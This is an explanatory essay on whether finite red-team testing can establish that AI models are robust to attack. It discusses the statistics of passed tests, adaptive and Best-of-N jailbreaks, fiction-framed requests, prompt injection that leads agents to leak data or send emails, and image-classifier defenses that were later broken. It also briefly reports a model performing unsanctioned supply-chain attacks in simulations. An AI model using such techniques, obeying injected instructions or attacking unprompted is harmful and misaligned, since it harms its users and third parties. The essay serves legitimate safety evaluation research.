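# Can finite testing establish that an AI model is robust to attack?

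## What does it mean to test an AI model for adversarial robustness?

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving as intended when someone deliberately chooses inputs to make it fail. To test for it, developers, government institutes and outside evaluators search for inputs that make the model misbehave, then report how many they found or how long the search took. Researchers worked out many of the basic ideas on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. The same ideas now apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers attack these models before release to learn whether a determined user could get help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

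### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody picked because it makes the model fail. In a classic demonstration, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) shifted a photograph's pixel values by roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The two versions look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, put them in different categories.

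The three researchers chose the direction of each shift by calculating whether raising or lowering that pixel value would push the network towards error. To explain why such tiny shifts suffice, they used a simpler, linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker may change each of *n* values by at most ε, the most damaging attack changes every value by the full ε, with the sign of its weight determining the harmful direction. The score then shifts by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight.

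A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. If ε is 0.007 and, for illustration, the weights have size 0.01, the attack moves the score by 10.5. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by about 0.03. A tester could therefore try random noise on many pictures without finding the failure that an attacker computes in one step. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable to the same attack.

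Attacks on chatbots use text rather than small changes to pixels, and the attacker doesn't need to hide anything. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a successful attack on a defended language model, in which the prompt presented a request for dangerous technical knowledge as background for a work of fiction. A human reader can immediately see what the prompt is meant to obtain. It counts as adversarial because a second language model found it by proposing many prompts, receiving a score for each, and learning from the scores which kinds worked.

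### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The fiction example is a jailbreak, a way for a user to get past a model's safeguards, which are the measures that stop it from giving harmful help. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one behavior, so an attacker who wants something else has to start again, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets its filters to block many cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) classes a jailbreak as "minor" if it gets into this margin and no further. A tester has to decide beforehand whether a minor jailbreak counts as a failure of the model, and two testers who decide differently can report opposite results from the same transcript.

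In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material the model will read for the user, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the user's wishes. Nasr and colleagues describe one kind of injection that presents the attacker's task as a step the model must complete before it can do what the user asked. If the attack succeeds, a model that can act on a computer may leak private data, delete files or send emails to strangers.

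### What the attacker may do, and what the claim says

A model's robustness depends on the attacker, so testers first need a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. In the GoogLeNet example, the attacker wants the network to give a wrong label, knows its internal workings, and may change each pixel value only slightly. For language models, Nasr and colleagues separate three levels of access. At the highest, the attacker can inspect the model's parameters and internal states. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, has this access. At the next level, the attacker can only send inputs, but sees the numerical scores the model gives to possible outputs. At the lowest, the attacker sees only the finished answer. Ordinary chatbot users have this level of access.

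How much computing power to grant the attacker is more contentious. Nasr and colleagues grant a large amount because, they argue, a defense that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours is not secure in the cryptographic sense. That standard is right for testing whether a defense works at all, but a developer who mainly fears amateurs could reasonably reply that needing a day on a cluster is a real obstacle. The two positions assume different threat models, and if a report doesn't state its threat model, readers can assume whichever they like.

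Once the threat model is fixed, it defines a set *S* of inputs that the attacker is able to submit. The robustness claim is then:

> For every input *x* in the allowed set *S*, the model behaves acceptably.

The claim covers every *x* in *S*, so a single *x* on which the model misbehaves refutes it, while a test that the model passes confirms it for only one *x*. *S* is also very large. If an attacker may leave each of 150,000 pixel values alone, raise it by one step or lower it by one step, the number of possible pictures has more than 70,000 digits. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different strings of just 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues report that one widely used automated attack makes 256,000 queries, in 500 rounds of 512, to find a string of that length. It can succeed only because it uses information from each round to guide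 the next, whereas drawing strings at random would be hopeless.

Language models add a further complication, because the same prompt can produce different answers on different occasions. Passing once on an input *x* therefore doesn't show that the model will always pass on *x*. Partly for this reason, evaluators often repeat their tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran each task ten times per model by default for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

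Ordinary quality measures capture average-case performance, which is how often a model fails on typical inputs. Worst-case robustness is instead about whether any allowed input makes it fail. Goodfellow and colleagues measured both kinds of failure on a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s. It was wrong on 1.6% of ordinary digits and on 99% of digits altered by the method described above, with a larger shift that still left them readable. Both error rates are correct, but the first weights inputs by how often they occur, while an attacker picks inputs that make the model fail.

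An attack success rate, the share of attack attempts on which the model fails, is also an average over the attacks that the tester happened to try, not a worst-case measure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got past the model's refusals (a separate filter might have caught it), so the model is not robust on every input in *S*. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. The next section uses statistics to assess what a long run of passes can establish short of full robustness.

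### The layers around a language model

The public uses a model combined with several safeguards, so a test result means little unless the reader knows which safeguards were switched on during the test.

In the innermost layer, developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The second layer consists of classifiers, which here are smaller models that watch the conversation and block harmful requests or answers. When a cybersecurity request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is blocked, it goes to an older model and the user is notified. Some of OpenAI's classifiers read the model's internal activity as well as its text. In the third layer, staff and programs search past use for patterns of abuse and act on them. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it judges to be higher risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026,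 adds measures against misbehavior by the model itself, such as isolated computing environments and continuous monitoring.

Anthropic calls the use of several layers of safeguards "defense in depth". Each layer is imperfect, and the hope is that an attacker who gets through one will run into another. A stricter filter, however, also blocks more legitimate work. The layers also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. AISI points out that once the weights are public, a user can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off the other layers.

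SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much a result can depend on which layers of safeguards are tested. OpenAI gave SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, several versions of one underlying model: some with full production safeguards, one with the biological classifiers off, and one with no biological safeguards at all. SecureBio gave them tasks that involved evading the checks DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. With production safeguards on, the model refused 100% of the requests. With the classifiers off, the first version refused 2.1%. A tester with only the production version would not have learned that nearly all the refusals depended on the classifiers. SecureBio considered this dependence a weakness, because a jailbreak could defeat the classifiers and OpenAI could disable them for trusted customers.

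### How testers go about it

Pre-release testing is testing by the developer, a government or an outside body before a model is generally available. The cheapest form is the static test suite, a list of attacks that testers write in advance and run unchanged against each model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on static jailbreaks, jailbreaks that unfold over several turns of conversation, and prompt injection. Developers also rerun old jailbreaks on each new model, which software engineers call regression testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes doing this for GPT-6 Astra.

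Independent bodies run their own test suites on released models, which makes it possible to compare developers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with a new one built on common adversarial techniques. It also gives credit for answering harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would score highest. The security company Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so that they stay out of training data, and draws its attacks from public competitions. For requests for help with chemical weapons, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance of a break within one attempt at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, though real attackers can try more than once.

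Another drawback of a fixed list is that nobody wrote it with the new model's defenses in mind. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack for the particular defense it faces. Much of this work is now automated. In the general scheme that Nasr and colleagues describe, a program repeatedly proposes prompts, scores the model's responses, and revises the most promising prompts. OpenAI, for example, ran new rounds of automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra with its latest in-house attack programs.

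People still find attacks that programs miss. In red-teaming, people or programs play the attacker, and in expert red-teaming, skilled specialists spend hours or days devising jailbreaks for one system. AISI reports the outcome as the time an expert needed. It tested two leading systems six months apart, and finding a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes for the first and just over 7 hours for the second. These results measure how much expert time an attack took. They don't show that an attack is impossible, since the testers succeeded against both systems.

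The two government bodies that recur in this field are AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. It signed agreements that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

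A government can test a model without attacking its safeguards. NIST notes that developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that it can find out what the model is capable of. Similarly, for *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI tested the model before release with its cybersecurity classifiers turned off, to see whether it would launch attacks that nobody had asked for. Such tests are useful, but they do not measure adversarial robustness. CAISI also tests safeguards, and has examined those of Claude Fable 5.

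### Two separate questions

SecureBio delivered preliminary findings from its test of GPT-6.2 Astra on October 30, 2026, four days after getting access. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every request on the same tasks with the classifiers still off. OpenAI released the model to the public on November 17.

Whether testing changed what the developer did in this episode is a question about cause and effect inside companies. The evidence is what developers fixed, when they fixed it, and whether they would have fixed it anyway, along with the rules that now require or encourage testing.

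A second question is whether the updated version is robust. That claim covers every request that an attacker within the threat model could write, but the perfect score covers only the requests in SecureBio's benchmark. Evidence on whether such a score can support the claim comes from statistics, mathematics and the record of earlier defenses, including many for image classifiers that passed their developers' tests and were later broken. Answering yes to the first question does not settle the second, because developers could repair every weakness that testing finds and an attacker might still find another.

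## What can a finite number of passed tests show?

Around 1970, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing a program can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The same asymmetry applies to claims that an AI model is robust. Passed tests still provide some evidence, and elementary statistics can be used to work out what they show.

### What a clean run establishes

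Suppose a tester draws *n* prompts at random and independently from a large pool, and the model passes on all of them. Let *p* be the model's true failure rate, meaning the chance that it fails on a prompt drawn from that pool. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians conventionally rule out any *p* that would make the clean run less than 5% likely. The values that remain satisfy

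> (1 − *p*)^*n* ≥ 0.05.

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The condition therefore becomes *p* ≤ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 passes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%.

The 95% means that a model with a true failure rate above 0.1% would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular model's failure rate is below 0.1% may not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the test.

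Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to published test suites for language models. AdvBench, a widely used collection, has 520 harmful requests, so a model that passes all of them could still fail at a rate of 0.57%. The largest suite in the review has 2,100 items, which brings the bound down to 0.14%. Kaur also turns the calculation round and asks how often a model with a given failure rate would pass everything:

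| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Passing all 520 prompts in a test is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100, because a model that fails that often would almost never pass them all. The same result is almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A regulator might think a model is equally likely to have a certain failure rate or half that rate, and that releasing a model with the higher rate would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. By Kaur's calculation, this regulator would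 need the model to pass 915 prompts without a failure if the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

All of this assumes that the tests are independent, and in real test suites they are not fully so. Test writers often produce many variants of one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 prompts then carry about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. Readers can rarely make this correction themselves. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found none that reported the correlation.

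### A small rate and many attempts

At a failure rate of 0.1%, a million queries produce about 1,000 failures. The chance that a single attacker succeeds at least once in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, and with 3,000 attempts it reaches 95%. By the rule of three, if a tester makes 3,000 attempts and none succeeds, the model's failure rate could still be about 0.1%, a rate at which an attacker who makes as many attempts would succeed 19 times out of 20.

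An attacker may not need to vary the prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

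These percentages may be too high, because a program judged the answers, and one misjudgment among 10,000 answers is enough to count a request as broken. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) compared two other automated judges with human verdicts on a small model's answers, and humans found only 14% of the answers flagged by one judge harmful, against 79% for the other. The direction of the result is not in doubt, though. Testers who collect one answer per prompt will miss failures that the same prompt produces one time in a thousand.

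### Why the bound does not carry over to an attacker

The rule of three applies to future inputs that come from the same pool as the tests, in the same proportions. A developer can roughly meet this condition for ordinary users by sampling test prompts from real traffic, but an attacker chooses inputs because they cause failures.

Kaur gives the extreme case, in which a model fails only within a small region of inputs that the tester almost never samples and the attacker almost always does. The failure rate is then close to zero in testing and close to 100% under attack. Without some assumption that links the tester's distribution of inputs to the attacker's, passing every test puts no upper limit on the failure rate under attack. More tests of the same kind don't help, since they only tighten the bound on the failure rate in testing.

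An attacker still has to find the region, and feedback makes that possible, as it did for the automated attack in the previous section. The model's replies usually give hints. A partial answer shows which wording got furthest, and even a refusal may indicate what triggered it. If the replies gave no hints, the attacker would have to guess, and the independent-tries calculation would apply again. The 63% figure applies to an attacker who learns nothing from 1,000 replies, so it is a poor guide to a skilled attacker's chances.

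Testers could try to sample from the attackers' distribution instead, but standard benchmarks may not represent it. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another standard collection of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is good evidence that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but it doesn't show how well they represent real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic to compare them with, and any such collection would go out of date as attackers dropped methods that no longer worked.

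The obvious remedy is to hire people who attack adaptively, but this changes what counts as a trial. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial, because the prompts are not independent. If three expert teams work separately, send 100 prompts each, and all fail, treating the 300 prompts as independent would give a bound of 1%. With three trials, the exact form of the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. The result is therefore compatible with a model that the next team of the same kind would break more often than not.

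One failed attack campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of benchmark prompts if the attackers are good at telling weak models from strong ones. Kaur gives the example of a team that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. The team is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one, so its failure is about as much evidence as 4,400 prompts without a failure would be for a failure rate of 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the team instead broke 85% of acceptable models, it would be only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable one, and its failure would be weak evidence. To measure these percentages, a tester has to have the team attack models whose weaknesses are already known. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often the attackers broke them. Even with those figures,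 the evidence applies only to attackers who work as that team did, not to someone with a new technique.

### How much of the input space tests can cover

Testing every possible input, rather than a sample, is infeasible. A machine running a billion tests per second since the Big Bang would have tried about one in 10^73 of the 10^100 possible 20-token strings. Even small images have too many variants to test. A 32-by-32-pixel thumbnail in three colours has 3,072 values, and trying only two settings for each would take 2^3072 tests, or about 10^925.

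The 3/*n* bound does not depend on the size of the pool, for the same reason that a poll of a few thousand people can describe a large country. But it limits only the proportion of failures, and an attacker needs just one failure. If 3,000 random 20-token strings all pass, the bound still allows 0.1% of the 10^100 possible strings to fail, which is 10^97 strings.

Ordinary programs raise the same difficulty. A program with 30 yes-or-no branches in a row has about a billion paths through it, and each further branch doubles the number. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) take up an argument by Symons and Horner that testers can never run all the paths of a realistic program. Anyone who infers the whole program's reliability from the tested paths must assume something about how errors are distributed among the rest. Spelda and Stritecky argue that red-teaming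 a language model requires the same kind of assumption, and that nobody can check it.

The most natural candidate assumption is smoothness, which means that a model behaves similarly on similar inputs. Let *f*(*x*) be the margin by which the model favors acceptable behavior on input *x*, and suppose that this margin never changes by more than *L* per unit of distance between inputs. If a test on *x* finds a positive margin, the model also behaves acceptably on every input less than *f*(*x*)/*L* away from *x*. With enough tests, these regions could overlap to cover all of *S*, and finite testing would amount to a proof.

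Neural networks seldom satisfy this assumption in a useful form, partly because *L* tends to be large. In the linear example from the previous section, with 150,000 pixel values and weights of average size 0.01, changing every value by one unit can move the score by 1,500. A picture with a margin of 10 is then safe only against changes of about 0.007 per value, which is the size of the shift that fooled GoogLeNet. No feasible number of tests could cover the space at that spacing. Suppose the two settings in the thumbnail grid above are one quarter and three quarters of the brightness range. Some pictures then differ from the nearest tested picture by a quarter of the range in every value, so even 10^925 tests would leave gaps dozens of times wider than the GoogLeNet shift.

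For text it is hard even to say which inputs are close together. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to attack anything. The meaning generally stayed the same, yet the estimated probability of a harmful answer often moved by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated probability of just under one in a million. For the most harmful of the 25 rewordings it was 19%. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical effect, of course, but an attacker would pick in the same way. (Developers can sometimes build the smoothness in: randomized smoothing averages a classifier's answers over noisy copies of an input, so that finite sampling does yield a guarantee, as a later section explains.)

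### The precedent in software reliability

Safety engineers ran into the limits of testing well before anyone applied them to AI, in work that involved no attacker. Designers of flight controls and similar systems had to meet failure probabilities of around one in a billion. At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how much testing it would take to confirm such a figure in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used the formula for repeated attempts given above. If each input causes a failure with probability *p*, then *n* inputs cause at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

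Their example is a system that may fail with probability 10^−9 during a ten-hour mission, or once per 10^10 hours on average. Testing a single copy would take an average of 1.1 million years to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate. For the more familiar requirement of at most one failure per billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours of testing without a failure.

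Requirements at that level also prompted Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). The 1993 paper observed that anyone who sets a numerical requirement also needs a rigorous demonstration that the system meets it, and that such demonstrations were usually missing for the most critical software. Littlewood later concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also acknowledges the difficulty.

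Developers also repair the software they test, and reliability growth modelling uses the resulting record of improvement to estimate reliability. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.08% after the sixth. On a logarithmic scale, the failure rates fall roughly on a straight line, which Butler and Finelli extended to the required level of about 3 × 10^−15 per input. The line reaches that level after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug is by then so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running the program. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the trend from six repairs continues unchanged through 17 more.

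By the same calculation, testing becomes feasible if a system receives inputs slowly in use and testers can feed them in quickly. For a system with one input a month and tests lasting a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli put the expected test time at 16 days. Developers of language models can test many copies in parallel and get through far more prompts than a flight-control laboratory could, but their users also work in parallel and send billions of queries a day. Attackers choose prompts to make a model fail, whereas a flight-control computer gets its inputs from pilots and the weather.

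### Extrapolating to rare failures

Since testers can't observe very rare failures directly, several groups have tried to predict them from more common ones. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, studied an attack that suits this purpose because it is simple. A program takes a harmful request, scrambles some letters, changes capitals at random, adds typing errors, and sends the result to the model. It repeats this with new random changes until the model complies or *N* attempts have failed. The researchers made up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests from HarmBench, and people reviewed every answer that the automated grader flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, complied with 0.6% of the plain requests when asked once. The attack succeeded on 41% of the requests with 100 attempts and on 78% with 10,000.

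The attack success rate (ASR) rose in a regular way, which the researchers described with a power law:

> −log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*).

On a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line, so a tester can fit it to small *N* and extend it. With the illustrative values *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.3, the success rate is 5% for one attempt, 69% for 1,000 and 83% for 10,000. Hughes and colleagues fitted the line to 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000 for text, and at 7,200 for images and audio, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. However, the forecasts were consistently too low where the final success rate was high, and in a safety test an underestimate is worse than an overestimate.

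The power law is puzzling because the failure rate for a single request should fall much faster. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *N* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this exponential decline for individual requests in the same jailbreaking data. The slower curve appears when one averages over requests that differ enormously in difficulty. The easy requests are broken early, so the remaining failures come mostly from the few requests with tiny values of *p*. The researchers proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent *b* arises exactly when the density of requests with success probability *p* behaves like *p*^(*b* − 1) near zero. This also explained an exception that Hughes and colleagues had noticed.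 The failure rate for Llama 3 8B fell faster than a power law because the attack broke every request within the budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the decline.

A forecast therefore depends on the requests that nobody has broken yet. The tester has recorded no successful attacks on these requests, so has to assume a shape for that part of the distribution. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities. It implies that the share of requests still unbroken after *N* attempts each falls roughly as *N*^(−*α*), where *α* depends on how many requests have a success probability close to zero. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points,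 against 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The paper also reports that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random scrambling was weaker than a more sophisticated attack on the first attempt but stronger by the fifteenth, so a tester who made only one attempt per request would have misjudged which attack was more dangerous.

Biroli disputes the shape of the curve. On small open-weight models, the exponent, which is constant in a power law, rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. A log-normal distribution of difficulty, which has fewer extremely hard requests than a power law needs, predicts this rise. When Biroli fitted each law to at most 100 attempts and extended it to 10,000, the power law misjudged the share of unbroken requests by a factor of 1.4 to 20. The Beta law was off by a factor of up to about 2,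 and Biroli's own law by at most about 1.2. These experiments mostly added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, and nobody has repeated them on frontier models. Still, curves fitted to the same 100 attempts can differ more than tenfold at 10,000, and a tester with only the first 100 would have trouble telling which to trust.

#### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked how dangerous the worst of many thousands of queries will be, given a few hundred that all fail to elicit a harmful answer. For each of 19 chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make it. They then measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance *p* that the model under test responds with the harmful content. This is much more informative than a pass or a fail, because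 queries with *p* = 10^−5 and *p* = 10^−12 both look like passes in a single try.

Their method borrows from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. They convert each *p* into the score *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Among the most dangerous queries, the logarithm of the share scoring above *ψ* should be roughly linear in *ψ*. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the top 1/*n* of queries. In effect, −log *p* for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has *p* = 10^−8 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−6, the exponent shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase. After two more increases, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is about 10^−3.4, or one in 2,400.

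Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, mostly for Claude models from 2024. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed normally distributed scores. Errors of this size may be tolerable for a developer who only needs to know whether a danger is remote or imminent, but they are too large for certifying that a failure rate is below a particular threshold.

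To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model can convey the same instructions in many other words. Angell and colleagues addressed this with importance sampling. They pushed the internal activity of a copy of the model in a direction that makes harmful answers more common, then sampled from the copy. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy, so an answer 1,000 times as likely under the copy counted as a thousandth of a failure. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure rate on a given prompt, and it took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around 10^−4. But the method needs access to the model's weights,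 which outside evaluators often lack.

At still lower probabilities, the estimates become less reliable. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied very small models and events with probabilities of 10^−5 to 10^−9. Methods that search through possible inputs often found no failing input and so gave an estimate of exactly zero, which a careless reader could mistake for safety. A method that works on the model's internal activity avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, so they need no unsafe copy, and repeatedly shift effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. Such methods get more information from each test, but they still estimate a rate under a distribution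 that the tester has chosen.

The forecasts share this restriction. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they leave attackers who adapt to the model for later work. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values come from one dataset and one attack and may change if either does. Biroli excludes attacks that improve a prompt step by step. None of the three forecasts therefore covers an adaptive attacker, however accurate they are for the attacks they do cover.

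Testers can instead search for failures as an attacker would, by optimizing prompts until the model misbehaves. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may turn up failures too contrived to occur in normal use. It may also miss real failures, because the tester searched the wrong kind of input or the optimization got stuck before it reached the worst case.

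## Why did image-classifier defenses that passed their tests keep breaking?

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers retested 32 published methods for protecting image classifiers from adversarial inputs and at least partly defeated 30 of them. Most of the designers had already searched for failures as an attacker would, but had found few.

### The discovery, 2013

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (September 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked classifiers that count about 100 keywords in a PDF file's structure to judge whether the file is malicious. Removing a keyword can corrupt a PDF, but adding one is easy, so their program only added keywords. At each step, it calculated which addition would make the file look harmless fastest. Linear classifiers almost always accepted a malicious file after 5 to 10 additions.

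Small neural networks seemed much more robust because their output barely changed over large regions of the input space. The attack program could not determine which addition would help, so it stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that made each file more like known harmless ones, the attack worked far more often. A tester who had run only the first version would have overestimated the networks' robustness.

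That December, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described the same weakness in large image-recognition networks and called the altered images "adversarial examples". The researchers made AlexNet, a leading network of the time, label a random selection of photographs as ostriches by changing pixel values by an average of about 0.65% of the brightness range. On handwritten digits, a network still classified about half the images correctly when random noise made them hardly readable, but computed changes roughly one-sixteenth as large fooled it every time. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so an attacker could prepare them on a substitute network.

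### How a gradient attack searches

Developers train a classifier by adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. A gradient attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss. The gradient gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value went up. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for both attack and defense. It repeats one update:

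> *x*_(*t*+1) = Proj_*S* [ *x*_*t* + *α* · sign(∇_*x* *L*(*x*_*t*, *y*)) ]

Here *x*_*t* is the image after *t* steps, *y* its correct label, *L* the loss and *α* the step size. The sign function discards the size of each pixel's gradient and keeps only its direction, so every pixel value moves up or down by *α*, or stays the same if its gradient is zero. Proj_*S* then moves any value outside the allowed set *S* back to the nearest allowed one.

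Most of the work below used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten categories, such as trucks and airplanes. The usual threat model lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Suppose a value starts at 100 and the step size is 2. If its gradient stays positive, the value rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108, where the projection keeps it. If the gradient turns negative on the way, the value falls again. The attack of Goodfellow and colleagues in the first section takes a single step of the full 8, so it cannot change direction partway.

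Testers run the attack on every test image and report the robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still labels correctly. A better attack may fool the model on more images, so the true robust accuracy can be lower than the reported figure but never higher.

### Ten detectors, 2017

By 2017 several groups had turned from trying to classify adversarial inputs correctly to detecting and rejecting them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject against three kinds of attacker. The first didn't know that a detector was in place. The second knew everything about the detector, including its parameters. The third knew how the detector had been trained but had to develop the attack on a copy.

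Grosse and colleagues built a detector by adding a category for adversarial inputs to a classifier. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the unaware attacker's images. The fully informed attacker succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network, and the attacker with a copy succeeded 98% of the time. The detector had learned to recognize images from attacks that weren't designed to avoid detection.

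A detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel relied on the border of digit images, where the pixels are almost always black. Ordinary attacks left faint marks there that the detector picked up. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference between original and attacked CIFAR-10 images, and even on digits an attacker could avoid detection by changing only features that the detector didn't check.

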